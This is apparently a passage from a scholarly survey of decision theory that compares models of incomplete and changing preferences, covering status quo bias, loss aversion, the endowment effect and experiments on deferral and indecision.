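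Bewley's own example shows how someone following the loose version can miss a better plan. A person is deciding how much to borrow against a future income of either 3 or 5, and puts the probability of the lower income between 1/6 and 1/3. There is a small chance that someone will later offer insurance, which pays two units if income is low in exchange for one unit if it is high. The person ignores this possibility and borrows 2. If the offer comes, buying a little insurance is an improvement if the probability of low income is 1/3 but not if it is 1/6, so they turn it down. But they could have planned to borrow slightly more and to insure the extra debt if the offer came. That plan would have been better at every probability in the range, however unlikely the offer was.

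Inertia also has the problem that the changing-preferences model had with the man at the news-stand, whose reference point could be either what he owned or what he usually had. If someone owns a pepperoni pizza but has already planned to swap it for mushroom, either pizza could be the status quo. It is mushroom on Bewley's surprise version, where the status quo is the plan, but pepperoni on the version most economists use. So both models need a rule for deciding which part of an agent's history matters.

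### Precedents and safe options

Another policy is to treat past choices as precedents. As the supplement to *Choices without preferences* defines it, the agent makes a swap if its preferences or past choices require it, including whatever follows from those choices by transitivity. Suppose the agent chooses B over A+. From then on it treats B as better than A+, and since it prefers A+ to A, it also treats B as better than A. If it later holds A and is offered B, it accepts, whereas an agent following status quo maintenance would refuse.

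The agent needs another rule for choices without a precedent. It could choose at random, always decline or always accept. Whichever it does, its choices increasingly resemble those of an agent with complete preferences. They still depend on history, but through the choices the agent remembers rather than what it currently holds. Two agents with the same preferences and the same pizza can respond differently to the same offer because they made different choices years ago.

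The policy requires a good memory, and in simulations it does less well against both random choice and status quo maintenance when the agent forgets some precedents. For options with two attributes, the supplement suggests a version that needs less memory, in which the agent remembers only the highest and lowest weights that its past choices allow. If the commuter turns down $25 a day for the extra hour, they can record that the hour is worth between $25 and $40. Each new choice of this kind narrows the range.

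The last policy is to choose the safest option, meaning the one whose worst score on any function is highest. For the pizza agent, A+ scores 3.1 and 2.1 on the two functions and B scores 2 and 3, so their worst scores are 2.1 and 2. The agent takes A+ whether or not it already holds B. This policy creates no path dependence, because it ranks every pair of options regardless of where the agent started. It also needs more information than unanimity, which uses only the order in which each function ranks the options. Comparing worst scores makes sense only if the functions share a common scale.

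The safest option isn't always the one the agent already has. Suppose a farmer will earn $100 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one, and puts the probability of a dry year between 0.4 and 0.7. An insurer offers a contract that guarantees the farmer $50 either way. Without insurance, the expected income is between $40 and $70, so the farmer's preferences don't rank the two options. Under status quo maintenance the farmer stays uninsured, but a farmer who chooses by the worst case compares $40 with $50 and buys the contract. Bewley points out that people who choose by the worst case would be very ready to buy insurance, while people with inertia might not trade in it even when their incomes carry very different risks.

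Gaps in an agent's preferences therefore aren't enough to make it path-dependent. The incomplete-preferences model explains the pizza agent only when combined with a policy that depends on the agent's history.

### A formal theory of choice from a status quo

Masatlioglu and Ok (2013) present the most general theory of this kind in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*. If their agent has no status quo, it maximises a utility function U, as in the standard theory. If it has a status quo x, it first discards every option that isn't appealing from the perspective of x, and then maximises U among the rest. Masatlioglu and Ok call this constraint psychological.

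Suppose U assigns 1 to cheese, 2 to pepperoni, 3 to mushroom and 4 to the pizza with both toppings. From cheese, every other pizza is appealing, but from pepperoni or mushroom, only the pizza with both toppings is. If this agent starts with cheese and is offered pepperoni and then mushroom, it takes pepperoni and keeps it, like the original pizza agent. But if it is offered the pepperoni and mushroom pizzas at the same time, it takes mushroom. The theory can therefore determine which of several improvements the agent takes from a menu, while status quo maintenance alone does not.

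Masatlioglu and Ok derive the model from conditions on observable choices. Apart from a technical requirement of continuity, there are three:

- For any fixed status quo, the agent chooses consistently. If it picks an option from a long menu, it still picks that option when other items disappear.
- Being the status quo never hurts an option. If the agent would give up x for y, it would also be willing to choose y over x with no status quo, and if it would choose y with no status quo, it would be willing to keep y.
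- A bad enough status quo makes no difference. If the agent would never insist on keeping x, and something on the menu clearly beats x when there is no status quo, it chooses as if it had no status quo.

Their example for the last condition is a person with job offers in Boston and San Diego whose only alternative is homelessness, which has no bearing on which job to take. They admit that the example favors the condition. Someone leaving a job in New York might lean towards Boston because it is also a big East Coast city, even if they would happily give up the New York job for either offer. The model rules this out, though a changing-preferences model could allow it.

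Suppose we strengthen the condition on status quo bias so that the agent would insist on keeping any option it would switch to. Then an option is appealing from x only if it does better than x on every criterion in a set. This is the same unanimity requirement as before, with criteria in place of utility functions.

The mathematics doesn't settle whether the criteria or U represents the agent's preferences. If the criteria do, the agent has incomplete preferences, and U is just a policy for choosing among acceptable improvements. If U does, the agent prefers mushroom all along, and its attachment to the pepperoni pizza stops it from getting what it wants. Masatlioglu and Ok lean towards this second reading when they describe the model as one of bounded rationality. We can't tell from choices alone which reading is right, but the answer determines whether we would do the agent a favour by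 swapping its pizza.

Gerasimou (2015) avoids this ambiguity by building a theory on a single preference relation that doesn't depend on the status quo and may have gaps. The same gaps explain why people keep the status quo when there is one and why they put off choosing when they can. Without gaps, the theory reduces to ordinary rational choice.

### Preference and implementation

*Choices without preferences* generalizes the distinction between preferences and policies by dividing the theory of rational choice into preference theory and implementation theory. Preference theory covers the rankings a rational agent may have, and implementation theory covers how an agent should act when its rankings don't settle every choice. Standard economics doesn't need implementation theory, because an agent with complete preferences only has to pick an option it ranks at least as high as every other.

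The paper's supplement compares policies by giving the same offers to two agents with the same preferences but different policies, and counting how often one ends up with something that both would definitely rank above what the other gets. It doesn't grade the policies on a single utility scale because the agents don't have one.

In the framework's psychological account, people first evaluate their options and then carry out a decision, and an effect such as reluctance to trade could arise at either stage. If a mug owner turns down $7, then according to loss aversion they have judged that losing the mug would be worse than gaining $7 would be good. Or they may have reached no judgement about whether the mug is worth more than $7, and they don't trade without one. The paper argues that this conservatism at the implementation stage explains the endowment effect better than loss aversion does.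 Its mug study found a similar pattern among people who weren't told to imagine owning anything.

It extends the argument to the sunk cost effect, where people continue with a project because of what they have already put into it, and to coherent arbitrariness, where people's valuations start from an arbitrary point but are then consistent with one another. An agent that treats its past choices as precedents would show coherent arbitrariness.

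A fair objection to implementation theory as a whole is that it makes the incomplete-preferences model too flexible. If we can pick a different policy for each experiment, we can fit nearly anything. Mandler makes the same objection to changing preferences. The objection is weaker against any particular policy, since each makes definite predictions once we know the agent's preferences and what counts as its status quo or its precedents. Bewley says that the testable predictions of his theory come largely from the inertia assumption. We therefore need to choose a policy in advance, just as we need to choose a reference point in the changing-preferences model.

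### Preferring the status quo

All this assumes that an agent that keeps what it has doesn't prefer it. Nebel (2015) disagrees in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, defining status quo bias as a disposition to prefer something because it is the status quo and arguing that this preference is sometimes fully rational. For example, when Coca-Cola replaced its original drink with New Coke in 1985, customers objected because they didn't want to lose the old drink, even though the new one had done much better in blind taste tests.

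Nebel thinks it is hard to find anything wrong with favouring the status quo on subjective theories of rationality, which judge a preference only by whether it serves the person's other preferences. Defining rational preferences as those we would have with full information doesn't rule out this bias, because people favour the status quo even when they aren't missing any relevant facts. Requiring people to ignore which option is the status quo would assume that the bias is irrational.

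On objective theories, the features of the options themselves give us reasons to prefer one over another. Nebel considers the view that we have reason to be biased towards valuable things that already exist. This reason is deeper than the bare fact that something is the status quo, but it would disappear if the thing weren't the status quo.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the Reversal Test to detect irrational status quo bias. If someone opposes increasing some quantity, we ask whether they would also oppose decreasing it. If so, they need to explain why the current level is best. For instance, many people who object to technologies for raising human intelligence would also object to lowering it. Nebel accepts several explanations, such as the drawbacks of switching or uncertainty about the alternatives, and adds another, the value of existing things.

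The incomplete-preferences model suggests another answer. Someone who opposes both changes may think only that neither is clearly an improvement, because each gains something and loses something else. They need not think the current level is best. This answer isn't available when only one value is at stake, because more of that value is then simply better.

Mandler also regards sticking to the status quo as rational, but as a way to act when one has no preference. Nebel infers preferences from the experiments more quickly. The experiments show that people choose an option more often when it is the status quo, and Nebel says this may be evidence of a pattern in what they prefer. That may be right, but an agent with gaps in its preferences and inertia would choose the same way.

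The two explanations seem to suit different cases. Nebel's fits best when someone cares about a particular person or thing, such as an old friend or a family house, and would say without hesitation that they prefer it to an equally good replacement. It is much less convincing for a mug someone received a few minutes ago, or for a pizza that differs from the alternative only in its topping.

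## When the two models predict the same choices, and when they differ

To compare the models, we can record which swaps an agent accepts without yet asking why. We write x T y if the agent, holding y, would give it up for x, and call T the accepted-trade relation. For the pizza agent, T contains the swaps from cheese to any other pizza and from either single topping to both toppings, but no swap between pepperoni and mushroom.

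Munro and Sugden note that the relation can leave pairs unranked even if all the agent's orderings are complete, because the refusals to trade in each direction come from different orderings. A family of complete orderings can therefore produce the same trades as a single incomplete one. Bleichrodt pointed out that choices can't reveal some rankings, but those rankings don't affect which trades the agent accepts. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007) shows that any two families of orderings that fit the same choices imply the same accepted trades.

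If nothing limits how preferences change, the changing-preferences model can fit any set of accepted trades, just as it can fit any record of purchases. For each y, we can choose an ordering that ranks everything the agent would trade y for above y and everything else below it. The incomplete-preferences model with status quo maintenance is more restrictive because it implies that the agent would trade y for x (x T y) exactly when it strictly prefers x to y (x ≻ y). The accepted trades must therefore have the structure of a strict preference.

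### Trades that a fixed ordering can explain

If T is transitive and has no cycles, a fixed ordering with gaps explains every swap. We let x ≻ y whenever x T y, and leave all other pairs unranked. An agent with these preferences that practises status quo maintenance accepts and refuses exactly the same offers. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues, 2022) allows f ≻ g to mean either that a person judges f better with enough conviction or that they choose f when g is the default.

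Most patterns of trade don't fit the incomplete-preferences model. Three options allow six swaps, so there are 64 possible patterns of acceptance and refusal. Only 19 of them fit, because the pattern must be transitive and free of cycles. Of the rest, 39 contain a cycle and 6 have no cycle but aren't transitive. With four options, 219 of 4,096 patterns fit, or about 5%. So if an agent's trades do fit, the incomplete-preferences model has passed a test it could have failed, while an unrestricted changing-preferences model would fit any pattern.

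The ordering we recover may be strange. In the theory that Echenique and colleagues propose, a person gives up g for f only if the worst case for f is better than the best case for g. The election ticket from earlier is worth between $40 and $60, and the same ticket with a dollar attached is worth between $41 and $61. Since $41 is less than $60, the owner refuses to swap the plain ticket for the better one. Bewley's agent would accept, because it compares the two tickets at each probability separately. Both agents have fixed preferences with gaps, and we can use their trades to identify which kind of gaps they have.

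### Cycles

In the smallest possible cycle, which Apesteguia and Ballester use as an example, someone wants y when they have x and wants x when they have y. Status quo maintenance rules this out because it would require both y ≻ x and x ≻ y. It also rules out longer cycles, since transitivity would make the agent prefer something to itself.

Loss aversion doesn't rule cycles out. Munro and Sugden construct one from the additive version of Tversky and Kahneman's theory, with these values for gains and losses:

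| | Gain 1 unit | Gain 2 units | Lose 1 unit | Lose 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 1 | 12 | 13 | −13 | −14 |
| Good 2 | 9 | 17 | −10 | −18 |

A person can trade in a circle even if every loss outweighs a gain of the same size. Suppose they start with one unit of good 1 and three of good 2. They will swap to two of each, because they value the gain at 12 and the loss at 10. They will then swap to three of good 1 and one of good 2, with the same gain and loss. From there they will swap back to where they started, because they value the two units of good 2 they gain at 17 and the two units of good 1 they lose at 14. This happens because of diminishing sensitivity, which means that each further unit of loss matters less than the one before. Gaining two units of good 1 one at a time was worth 24, but losing both at once counts for only 14. Munro and Sugden know of no evidence that people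 trade in circles like this.

A cycle refutes fixed preferences only if we also assume status quo maintenance, meaning that the agent keeps what it has when it can't rank the options. An agent that can't rank x and y but accepts any unranked offer would also swap back and forth. To attribute the cycle to changing preferences, we need some reason to think that the agent wanted each swap and wasn't just willing to make it.

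### Refusing the direct swap

T can also be free of cycles without being transitive. Apesteguia and Ballester describe an agent that wants as much of a good as possible, but considers only amounts within a certain multiple of what it has now. If the multiple is three, the agent will trade 1 unit for 3 and 3 for 9, but not 1 directly for 9. In the incomplete-preferences model, the first two trades imply 3 ≻ 1 and 9 ≻ 3, and therefore 9 ≻ 1, so the model wrongly predicts that the agent will accept the direct trade.

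A person with ordinary-looking preferences can accept two trades in a row but refuse a single trade that leads to the same bundle. In one example from a family of preferences that Munro and Sugden propose, a person who owns r₁ and r₂ units of two goods ranks every bundle (x₁, x₂) by r₁/x₁ + r₂/x₂, where lower is better. Their own bundle always scores 2. Starting with (1, 8), they accept (2, 6), which scores 1.83. Once they own (2, 6), they accept (4, 4.5), which also scores 1.83. But if someone had offered them (4, 4.5) at the beginning, it would have scored 2.03 and they would have refused.

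In this example, the incomplete-preferences model's only error is to predict some trades that the person refuses. As long as there are no cycles, we can find a fixed ordering on which every accepted trade is an improvement. Multiplying the two quantities gives one here, since the product rises from 8 to 12 to 18. Munro and Sugden call such an ordering the person's long-run preference. It describes where the trades lead, but it doesn't explain why the person refuses to make the whole change in one trade. A defender of fixed preferences could say that the person also avoids large changes, even when they are definite improvements, but this is no longer status quo maintenance.

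Sagi's *Anchored preference relations* (2006) studies a condition that excludes both cycles and refused shortcuts. Under this condition, an agent that would give up y for x must also rank x above y from every other reference point, so it never regrets a swap after its reference point moves. Suppose the agent would swap z for y and y for x. At z, it ranks y above z and, by Sagi's condition, x above y. Its ordering at z is transitive, so it would also swap z directly for x.

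According to Sagi, a surprising number of models violate the condition, including cumulative prospect theory, a later version of Tversky and Kahneman's theory of risky choice. Any reference-dependent theory with smooth indifference curves also violates it if some nearby option is always better. Someone with a smooth curve through y has one exact exchange rate there, and accepts any small enough trade at a better rate. If those trades must also be improvements from every other reference point, then every reference point must give the same exchange rate at y. The same holds at every other bundle, so the reference point would make no difference.

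### Loss aversion as a range of weights

Constant loss aversion has a kink at the reference point instead of a smooth curve, and a fixed ordering can explain every swap it produces. Suppose an agent weights each unit of two goods at 1 and counts losses double. It accepts a trade that gains 3 units of one good and loses 1 unit of the other, because 3 − 2 = 1. It refuses a trade that gains only 1.5 units for the same loss, because 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.

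Now take an agent that isn't averse to losses but doesn't know exactly how much either good is worth. It considers every weight between 1 and 2 reasonable for each good, and accepts a trade only if it is an improvement under every combination of these weights. The trade of +3 for −1 is worth least when the good gained has weight 1 and the good lost has weight 2. Even then it is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so the agent accepts. At the same weights, +1.5 for −1 is worth −0.5, so the agent refuses, although the trade would be worth +0.5 if both weights were 1.

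The two agents agree about every swap. For any trade, the least favourable weights are 1 for anything gained and 2 for anything lost, and the loss-averse agent uses these weights. Its value for a trade is therefore the lowest that any pair of weights in the range gives, so it is positive exactly when every pair gives the trade a positive value. The same argument works for more than two goods, other coefficients of loss aversion and nonlinear utilities.

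This is why Mandler's shortcut in the *Introduction*, which checks only the utility function that values a change least, produces the same trades as loss aversion. The mug owner from earlier, who buys at $2.50 and sells at $10, might dislike losses, or might think only that a mug is worth somewhere between those two sums, and we can't tell which from the buying and selling prices.

Constant loss aversion also meets Sagi's condition. From any third endowment, each unit of difference between x and y counts for at least 1 and at most 2. So if trading x for y is worthwhile when all gains count 1 and all losses count 2, y is also preferred to x from the third endowment. This argument fails under diminishing sensitivity, which can therefore produce cycles.

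### A choice between two improvements

The two agents behave differently when they have more than one way to improve on what they have. Suppose each owns four units of each good and can keep them or change its holdings by (+3, −1) or (+1, +0.5). For the loss-averse agent, the changes are worth 1 and 1.5, so it always chooses (+1, +0.5). The other agent prefers both changes to keeping what it has, but can't rank them. The changes are worth 1 and 2 if the goods have weights of 1 and 2, but 5 and 2.5 if the weights are 2 and 1.

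The theory of Masatlioglu and Ok settles a choice between two improvements, which status quo maintenance alone leaves open. If its utility function gives both goods a weight of 1, the agent takes (+3, −1), because the total gain is 2 and the other improvement's is 1.5. So the two theories make opposite predictions about this menu, even though they agree about every swap offered on its own.

We can test the two theories by giving some people (4, 4) and others nothing, then letting everyone choose between ending up with (7, 3) or (5, 4.5). Both theories predict that people who start with nothing take (7, 3). Loss aversion predicts that people who start with (4, 4) take (5, 4.5), because the unit they would lose by taking (7, 3) counts double. Masatlioglu and Ok's theory predicts that these people too take (7, 3).

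Apesteguia and Ballester show that this kind of difference matters in general. They start from an earlier model in Masatlioglu and Ok's *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005), which combines an incomplete ordering with a completion of it, a complete ordering that keeps every definite preference and fills the gaps. The incomplete ordering determines whether the agent moves at all, and the completion determines where it moves. If there are finitely many options, a family of complete orderings produces the same choices as such a pair exactly when the family meets four conditions. Three of them build in a bias towards the reference point. Under the fourth, upper independence, the agent must rank any two options it prefers to its endowment as it would rank them without an endowment. Constant loss aversion violates upper independence in the example just given.

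However, the two models predict the same choices if the agent with a range of weights picks whichever change has the highest worst-case value. The worst cases here are 1 and 1.5, so it picks (+1, +0.5). Since a change's worst-case value always equals its loss-averse value, this agent makes the same choices as the loss-averse one on every menu and from every endowment. Choices among goods then couldn't distinguish the two models, and we would have to ask what the agent judges to be better. The tests below therefore compare loss aversion with particular choice policies, not with incomplete preferences in general.

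### Observations that could separate the models

The simplest test is to offer a choice between the mug and some cash to a person who holds neither. With the numbers above, a loss-averse person takes the mug if the cash is up to $5 and takes the cash if it is more. A person who thinks the mug is worth between $2.50 and $10 has no preference between the mug and any sum in that range. If they choose at random within the range, their choices will be mixed throughout it, while the loss-averse person switches once. We need several choices from each person to see this, because a group of loss-averse people with different tastes would also produce mixed choices.

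To tell the models apart, a test should start the person with nothing, or with something clearly worse than both options. Suppose the agents with weights of 1 to 2 can have (2, 6) or (6, 2), and wouldn't swap either for the other. If they start with (2, 5), both models predict that they take (2, 6), because it is a pure gain and (6, 2) involves a large loss. If they start with (5, 2), both models predict that they take (6, 2). This pattern therefore doesn't show that preferences changed, though experimenters might conclude that it does.

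Small improvements are more informative when the person owns neither good than when they already own one. We find a sum of money at which someone who owns neither the mug nor the money says they have no preference, and then add 25 cents. A loss-averse person should have no preference only at $5, and should choose the money once we add the 25 cents. A person with incomplete preferences might have no preference at $4, $4.25 or $6. Real people are less exact, and someone who is roughly indifferent may not notice 25 cents. We should therefore check whether the range of sums at which they have no preference is about as wide as the difference between their buying and selling prices, as it should be if their preferences are incomplete.

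People may also pay to postpone a choice. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues ran experiments with real goods in which some participants had to choose, while others could defer at a small cost. A loss-averse agent with values of 1 and 1.5 has no reason to pay, since it already knows what it wants. An agent that can't rank the options might pay to avoid deciding. But a person with complete preferences would also pay if they expected to learn something useful, or expected their tastes to change and wanted to keep their options open. Deferral therefore distinguishes the two models best when waiting brings no new information and the delay is short.

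Attitudes to gambles may also help distinguish the two models. If a single dislike of losses explains both the endowment effect and these attitudes, people with a large gap between their buying and selling prices should also be especially reluctant to accept gambles in which they could lose money. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) proposes a model in which people are unsure about trade-offs and apply caution. The model produces an endowment effect even when it treats gains and losses symmetrically. It also implies that people are either averse or neutral to losses in risky choices, but that this is unrelated to the endowment effect.

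The strongest evidence against fixed preferences would be the reversal of a definite preference. Suppose someone who isn't used to coffee would gladly swap a cup of it for tea, but after a year of drinking coffee at work, they would swap tea for coffee. No fixed ordering with status quo maintenance allows both swaps, however incomplete it is. Constant loss aversion doesn't allow them either, because it meets Sagi's condition, so such a reversal would point towards habit formation or some other lasting change. The person must actually make both swaps, without having learned anything new about either drink. Keeping whichever drink they have isn't enough, because both models predict that for an unranked pair.

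## What experiments show about change and incompleteness

In 1989, the economist Jack Knetsch ran the best-known experiment on the endowment effect. He gave some people a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offered each person a swap. Most people in both groups refused. Knetsch had handed out the goods without regard to anyone's tastes, so if people had fixed and complete preferences and swapping was easy, about the same share of each group should have gone home with a mug. The result is evidence against the textbook model of the consumer, but it doesn't show whether people's preferences changed or were incomplete, because both models predict it.

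In 1990, Knetsch, Daniel Kahneman and Richard Thaler measured the effect in money. Owners, who had just received a mug, asked much more for it than buyers would pay. A third group, the choosers, had no mug and said at each of several prices whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Choosers and owners faced the same outcomes, a mug or cash, but choosers valued the mug far less than owners did and only slightly more than buyers did.

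Loss aversion explains this well, provided that people don't treat the money they spend on a mug as a loss. The incomplete-preferences model explains it less well. Status quo maintenance accounts for the difference between owners and buyers, but choosers have no status quo to maintain, so the model needs something else to explain why their valuations were so close to the buyers'.

Later experiments showed that the effect depends on procedure and experience. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler suspected that people misunderstood the pricing task or treated it like haggling, where sellers name high prices out of habit. When they explained the task carefully, let people practise and kept answers anonymous, the gap for mugs disappeared. John List found that experienced traders of sports memorabilia were much more willing than novices to swap an item he had given them.

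Both changing and incomplete preferences can explain List's finding. Traders expect to part with their goods, so if reference points depend on expectations, selling isn't a loss for them. Traders also know what things sell for, so someone who plans to resell can rank two goods by price even if they couldn't choose which one to keep. Plott and Zeiler's result is harder for both models to explain, because a clearer explanation of the pricing task shouldn't reverse a change in preferences or fill a gap in them.

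### A price gap without ownership

The supplement to *Choices without preferences* reports a study that divides the choosers into two groups. 470 undergraduates at a business school in San Diego looked at a picture of a university mug and each answered one of four questions. The analysis covers the 464 who gave a precise sum below $50.

| Imagined situation | Question | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
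| Owns the mug | Above what price would you sell it? | $11.23 |
| Could buy the mug | Below what price would you buy it? | $7.02 |
| Must choose mug or money | Above what sum would you take the money? | $9.50 |
| Must choose mug or money | Below what sum would you take the mug? | $7.36 |

A chooser with complete preferences would give the same answer to both questions, the sum at which they would switch from the mug to the money. The loss-averse person described earlier, who values the mug at $5 when they own neither good, would say $5 both times. But the two groups' answers differed by $2.14 (p = 0.01). Nobody in either group had imagined owning the mug, so attachment to it can't explain the difference.

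The proposed explanation is that people avoid committing themselves when they have no clear view. The wording came from an earlier study of vague words, in which Italian participants said on average that a man is tall at 181.5 cm or above, while others said that he is not tall at 160.5 cm or below. A man of 170 cm fell into neither category. Similarly, $8 may be neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the mug.

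However, the gap with ownership was $4.21, about twice as large. The difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.079), but this doesn't mean that they were equal. A rough calculation from the reported means and standard deviations suggests that ownership contributed between nothing and about $4. Averaged over both wordings, choosers valued the mug at $8.43, which is closer to the buyers' figure than to the sellers', as in 1990. The study is good evidence that a price gap can occur without attachment, but much weaker evidence that attachment plays no part in the usual gap.

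The money and the mug were also imaginary. Each person answered only one question, so we can't observe a range of undecided sums in any individual. A person with an exact switching point who wasn't sure where it lay might give cautious answers too. If they had to complete the sentence "for any amount above this, I would take the money", they could name a high sum to be safe.

### Arbitrary starting prices

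If people have no exact value for a good, something irrelevant might supply one. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested this in 2003 by asking students whether they would buy various products at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Their answers showed the coherent arbitrariness mentioned earlier, because those with high digits offered more than those with low digits, but students still offered more for a better bottle of wine than for an ordinary one.

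A changing-preferences model can describe the same result by saying that the starting price altered how much the students wanted the wine. To favour incomplete preferences instead, we would need to find that a starting price can move a valuation only within some range. The effect may also be less robust than it first seemed, because Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis later ran similar experiments and found much weaker effects.

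The way a question is asked can also affect which option people appear to prefer. Cailloux and Destercke cite a comparison between choosing and matching. In matching, people fill in a missing figure to make two options equally attractive, and the experimenter infers which one they prefer. One option was chosen by 48% of 104 people, but only 12% of 170 people favoured it under matching. Ownership was the same in both groups, so a theory based on endowments can't explain the difference. If people have no settled view of the trade-off, their answers might well depend on the procedure. But we would also see this result if people had a settled view and one of the procedures distorted it.

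### Does choosing change preferences?

The classic evidence that choices change preferences comes from a 1956 experiment by the psychologist Jack Brehm. He asked women to rate household items, let them choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate everything again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Brehm took this to mean that people revise their preferences to justify a difficult choice.

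Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that the ratings could move apart even if preferences stayed the same. Suppose someone's true ratings are 7 out of 10 for a kettle and 5 for a toaster, but errors in the first ratings put both at 6. Given a choice between them, the person will probably take the kettle, which reveals a preference that the first ratings didn't show. If the second ratings are accurate, they will be 7 and 5, two points apart, even though the person's tastes haven't changed.

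To test whether ratings can move apart without a choice causing it, Chen and Risen had some people rate the items twice before choosing. The ratings of the item they later chose and the one they later rejected did move apart. Experimenters have since controlled for this by using such groups as a baseline, or by having people choose between hidden options so that the choice couldn't reveal their tastes. In 2021, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined the results of experiments with such controls and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

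This is the best support in this group of experiments for preferences that change with history. But Brehm's design uses pairs that people rate about equally, where we would also expect preferences to be incomplete. If someone can't rank a kettle and a toaster, chooses the kettle and from then on prefers kettles, they have formed a new preference without reversing an earlier one. The design doesn't test whether definite preferences reverse, which would count most heavily against the incomplete-preferences model.

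### Paying not to choose

Experimenters who test directly for incompleteness usually let people decline to choose. Costa-Gomes and colleagues used five headsets with similar prices but different strengths. One, for example, was wireless but came from a little-known brand. Participants at the University of St Andrews went through all 26 menus of two to five headsets. Some had to pick a headset from every menu, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now".

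At the end, a computer drew one menu for each person, who then made a final choice from it. One person in four won the headset they had chosen. Winners who had earlier deferred choosing from that menu paid £1 in the 2013–14 experiment and 50p in the 2018 one, while those who changed an earlier choice paid £4 or £6. The 2013–14 experiment let people try the headsets before their final choice, which gave them a reason to defer. The 2018 experiment gave them no new information.

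About 35% of the people who could defer choosing did so at least once, and those who did deferred at nearly half of their menus. Among people who had to choose, 57% made perfectly consistent choices, compared with 71% of those who could defer. The difference is significant when the two experiments are combined (p = 0.018) but not in either alone. Most of the difference comes from people who scored as indecisive on a personality questionnaire. Of these, 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer. Among decisive people, the figures were 70% and 72%.

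We would expect this if forcing people to choose between options they can't compare produces contradictions. But people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of people who would have been consistent if they had chosen at random from the same menus. The correction reduces the 14-point difference to about 4 points (60.9% against 57.0%).

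They also compare a model of complete preferences with a model of incomplete preferences, in which a person chooses a headset only if it is at least as good as every other on the menu, and otherwise defers. The incomplete model fits better for 81% of the 54 people who deferred at least once, and fits 30% of them perfectly. The 81% overstates the support for incompleteness, because the complete model counts every deferral as an error. The perfect fits are stronger evidence, since they require a single incomplete ordering to explain all of a person's choices and deferrals.

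The earlier experiment included menus with only one headset, and 58 people paid to defer at one or more of these, even though there was nothing to compare. They made up about four in ten of those who could defer and had passed the comprehension quiz. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. The main results hold when they are included, but some of them must have deferred for reasons unrelated to gaps in their preferences.

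An earlier design by Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer, described by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, comes closer to the small-improvement test. People could keep both a gamble and a sum of money available for a week, or commit at once to a slightly improved version of either. Someone who keeps both available has turned down a small improvement to each. If their preferences were complete and wouldn't change, they would do better to commit, because the improved version of the option they prefer beats anything they could choose later. Keeping both makes sense if they hope to make up their mind during the week or think their tastes may change.

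### Separating indifference from indecision

A person who defers might also be indifferent and see no point in choosing. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) therefore let people select several options from the same menu. Each option was a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total, and each person saw 50 menus. Someone who selected everything on a menu received one of the options at random, which a person who likes them all equally would not mind. In one of the two treatments, people could also pay a small fee to defer.

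Indifference and indecision then lead to different choices. Whenever two pairs of cards are both available, a person who is indifferent between them selects both or neither, while a person who can't rank them and defers in such cases selects neither.

Gerasimou counts a model as explaining someone well if it is within about five decisions of a perfect fit. By this standard, complete preferences best explain 33% of people and incomplete preferences 22%, while neither model fits the remaining 45% well. Random choices would almost never come this close to either model. Of the 37 people whom the deferral model fitted best, 30 had both indifferences and gaps in their preferences, so the distinction between the two is empirical as well as philosophical. The results also suggest that people are often exactly indifferent between gift cards, as we might expect with a few discrete options instead of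 finely divisible goods.

Other data give less support to incomplete preferences. Bouacida, who also observed every option that people were willing to choose from a menu, found that complete preferences could explain 40% of the choice patterns, and that allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more. A model with complete preferences and choices that vary with the menu explained 96%, though that model is more flexible and so rules out far fewer patterns. The difference from Gerasimou's results may come partly from whether people could defer choosing. When they can't, incomplete preferences can only show up as inconsistent choices, which several other models also explain.

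Existing data can't easily settle whether preferences change or are incomplete. In *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025) consider an analyst who can't choose the menus people face and may see only some of the options they would choose. Under these conditions, testing a model of complete preferences is comparatively easy, but testing one without completeness is computationally hard, and refuting it may even require infinitely many observations.

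### "I don't know" in choices between gambles

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) let more than 1,300 people say that they didn't know which of two gambles they preferred. A typical gamble paid $2 if a dictionary's word of the day on a certain date was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from their answers, used the estimates to predict their choice in a question they never saw, and paid them according to that prediction. People therefore had a reason to answer when they knew their preference and to say so when they didn't.

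In the main sample, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know which gamble they preferred, but this happened in only about 3% of comparisons. In a version with more complicated and ambiguous gambles, 76% reported at least one such gap in their preferences.

People also answered the same questions without the option of skipping. They violated transitivity far more often in this version, and the gaps and indifferences they had reported could explain about a third of the violations. Between the two versions, 95% of people reversed at least one strict preference. Nielsen and Rigotti count such reversals as indirect evidence of gaps, which would make incompleteness nearly universal. That conclusion seems too strong, because a person who clicks the wrong button once in a long series of questions would count too. They point out that the questions with the most reversals were the ones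 that other people most often skipped, but mistakes should also be most frequent on hard questions.

Most of the gaps in people's preferences in the experiment seem to reflect unsettled attitudes to risk, rather than the unsettled probabilities in Bewley's theory. If vague beliefs about the probability caused the gaps, people who were sure of it should have had few of them, but 36% of those people reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti announced the probability, the share reporting gaps stayed the same.

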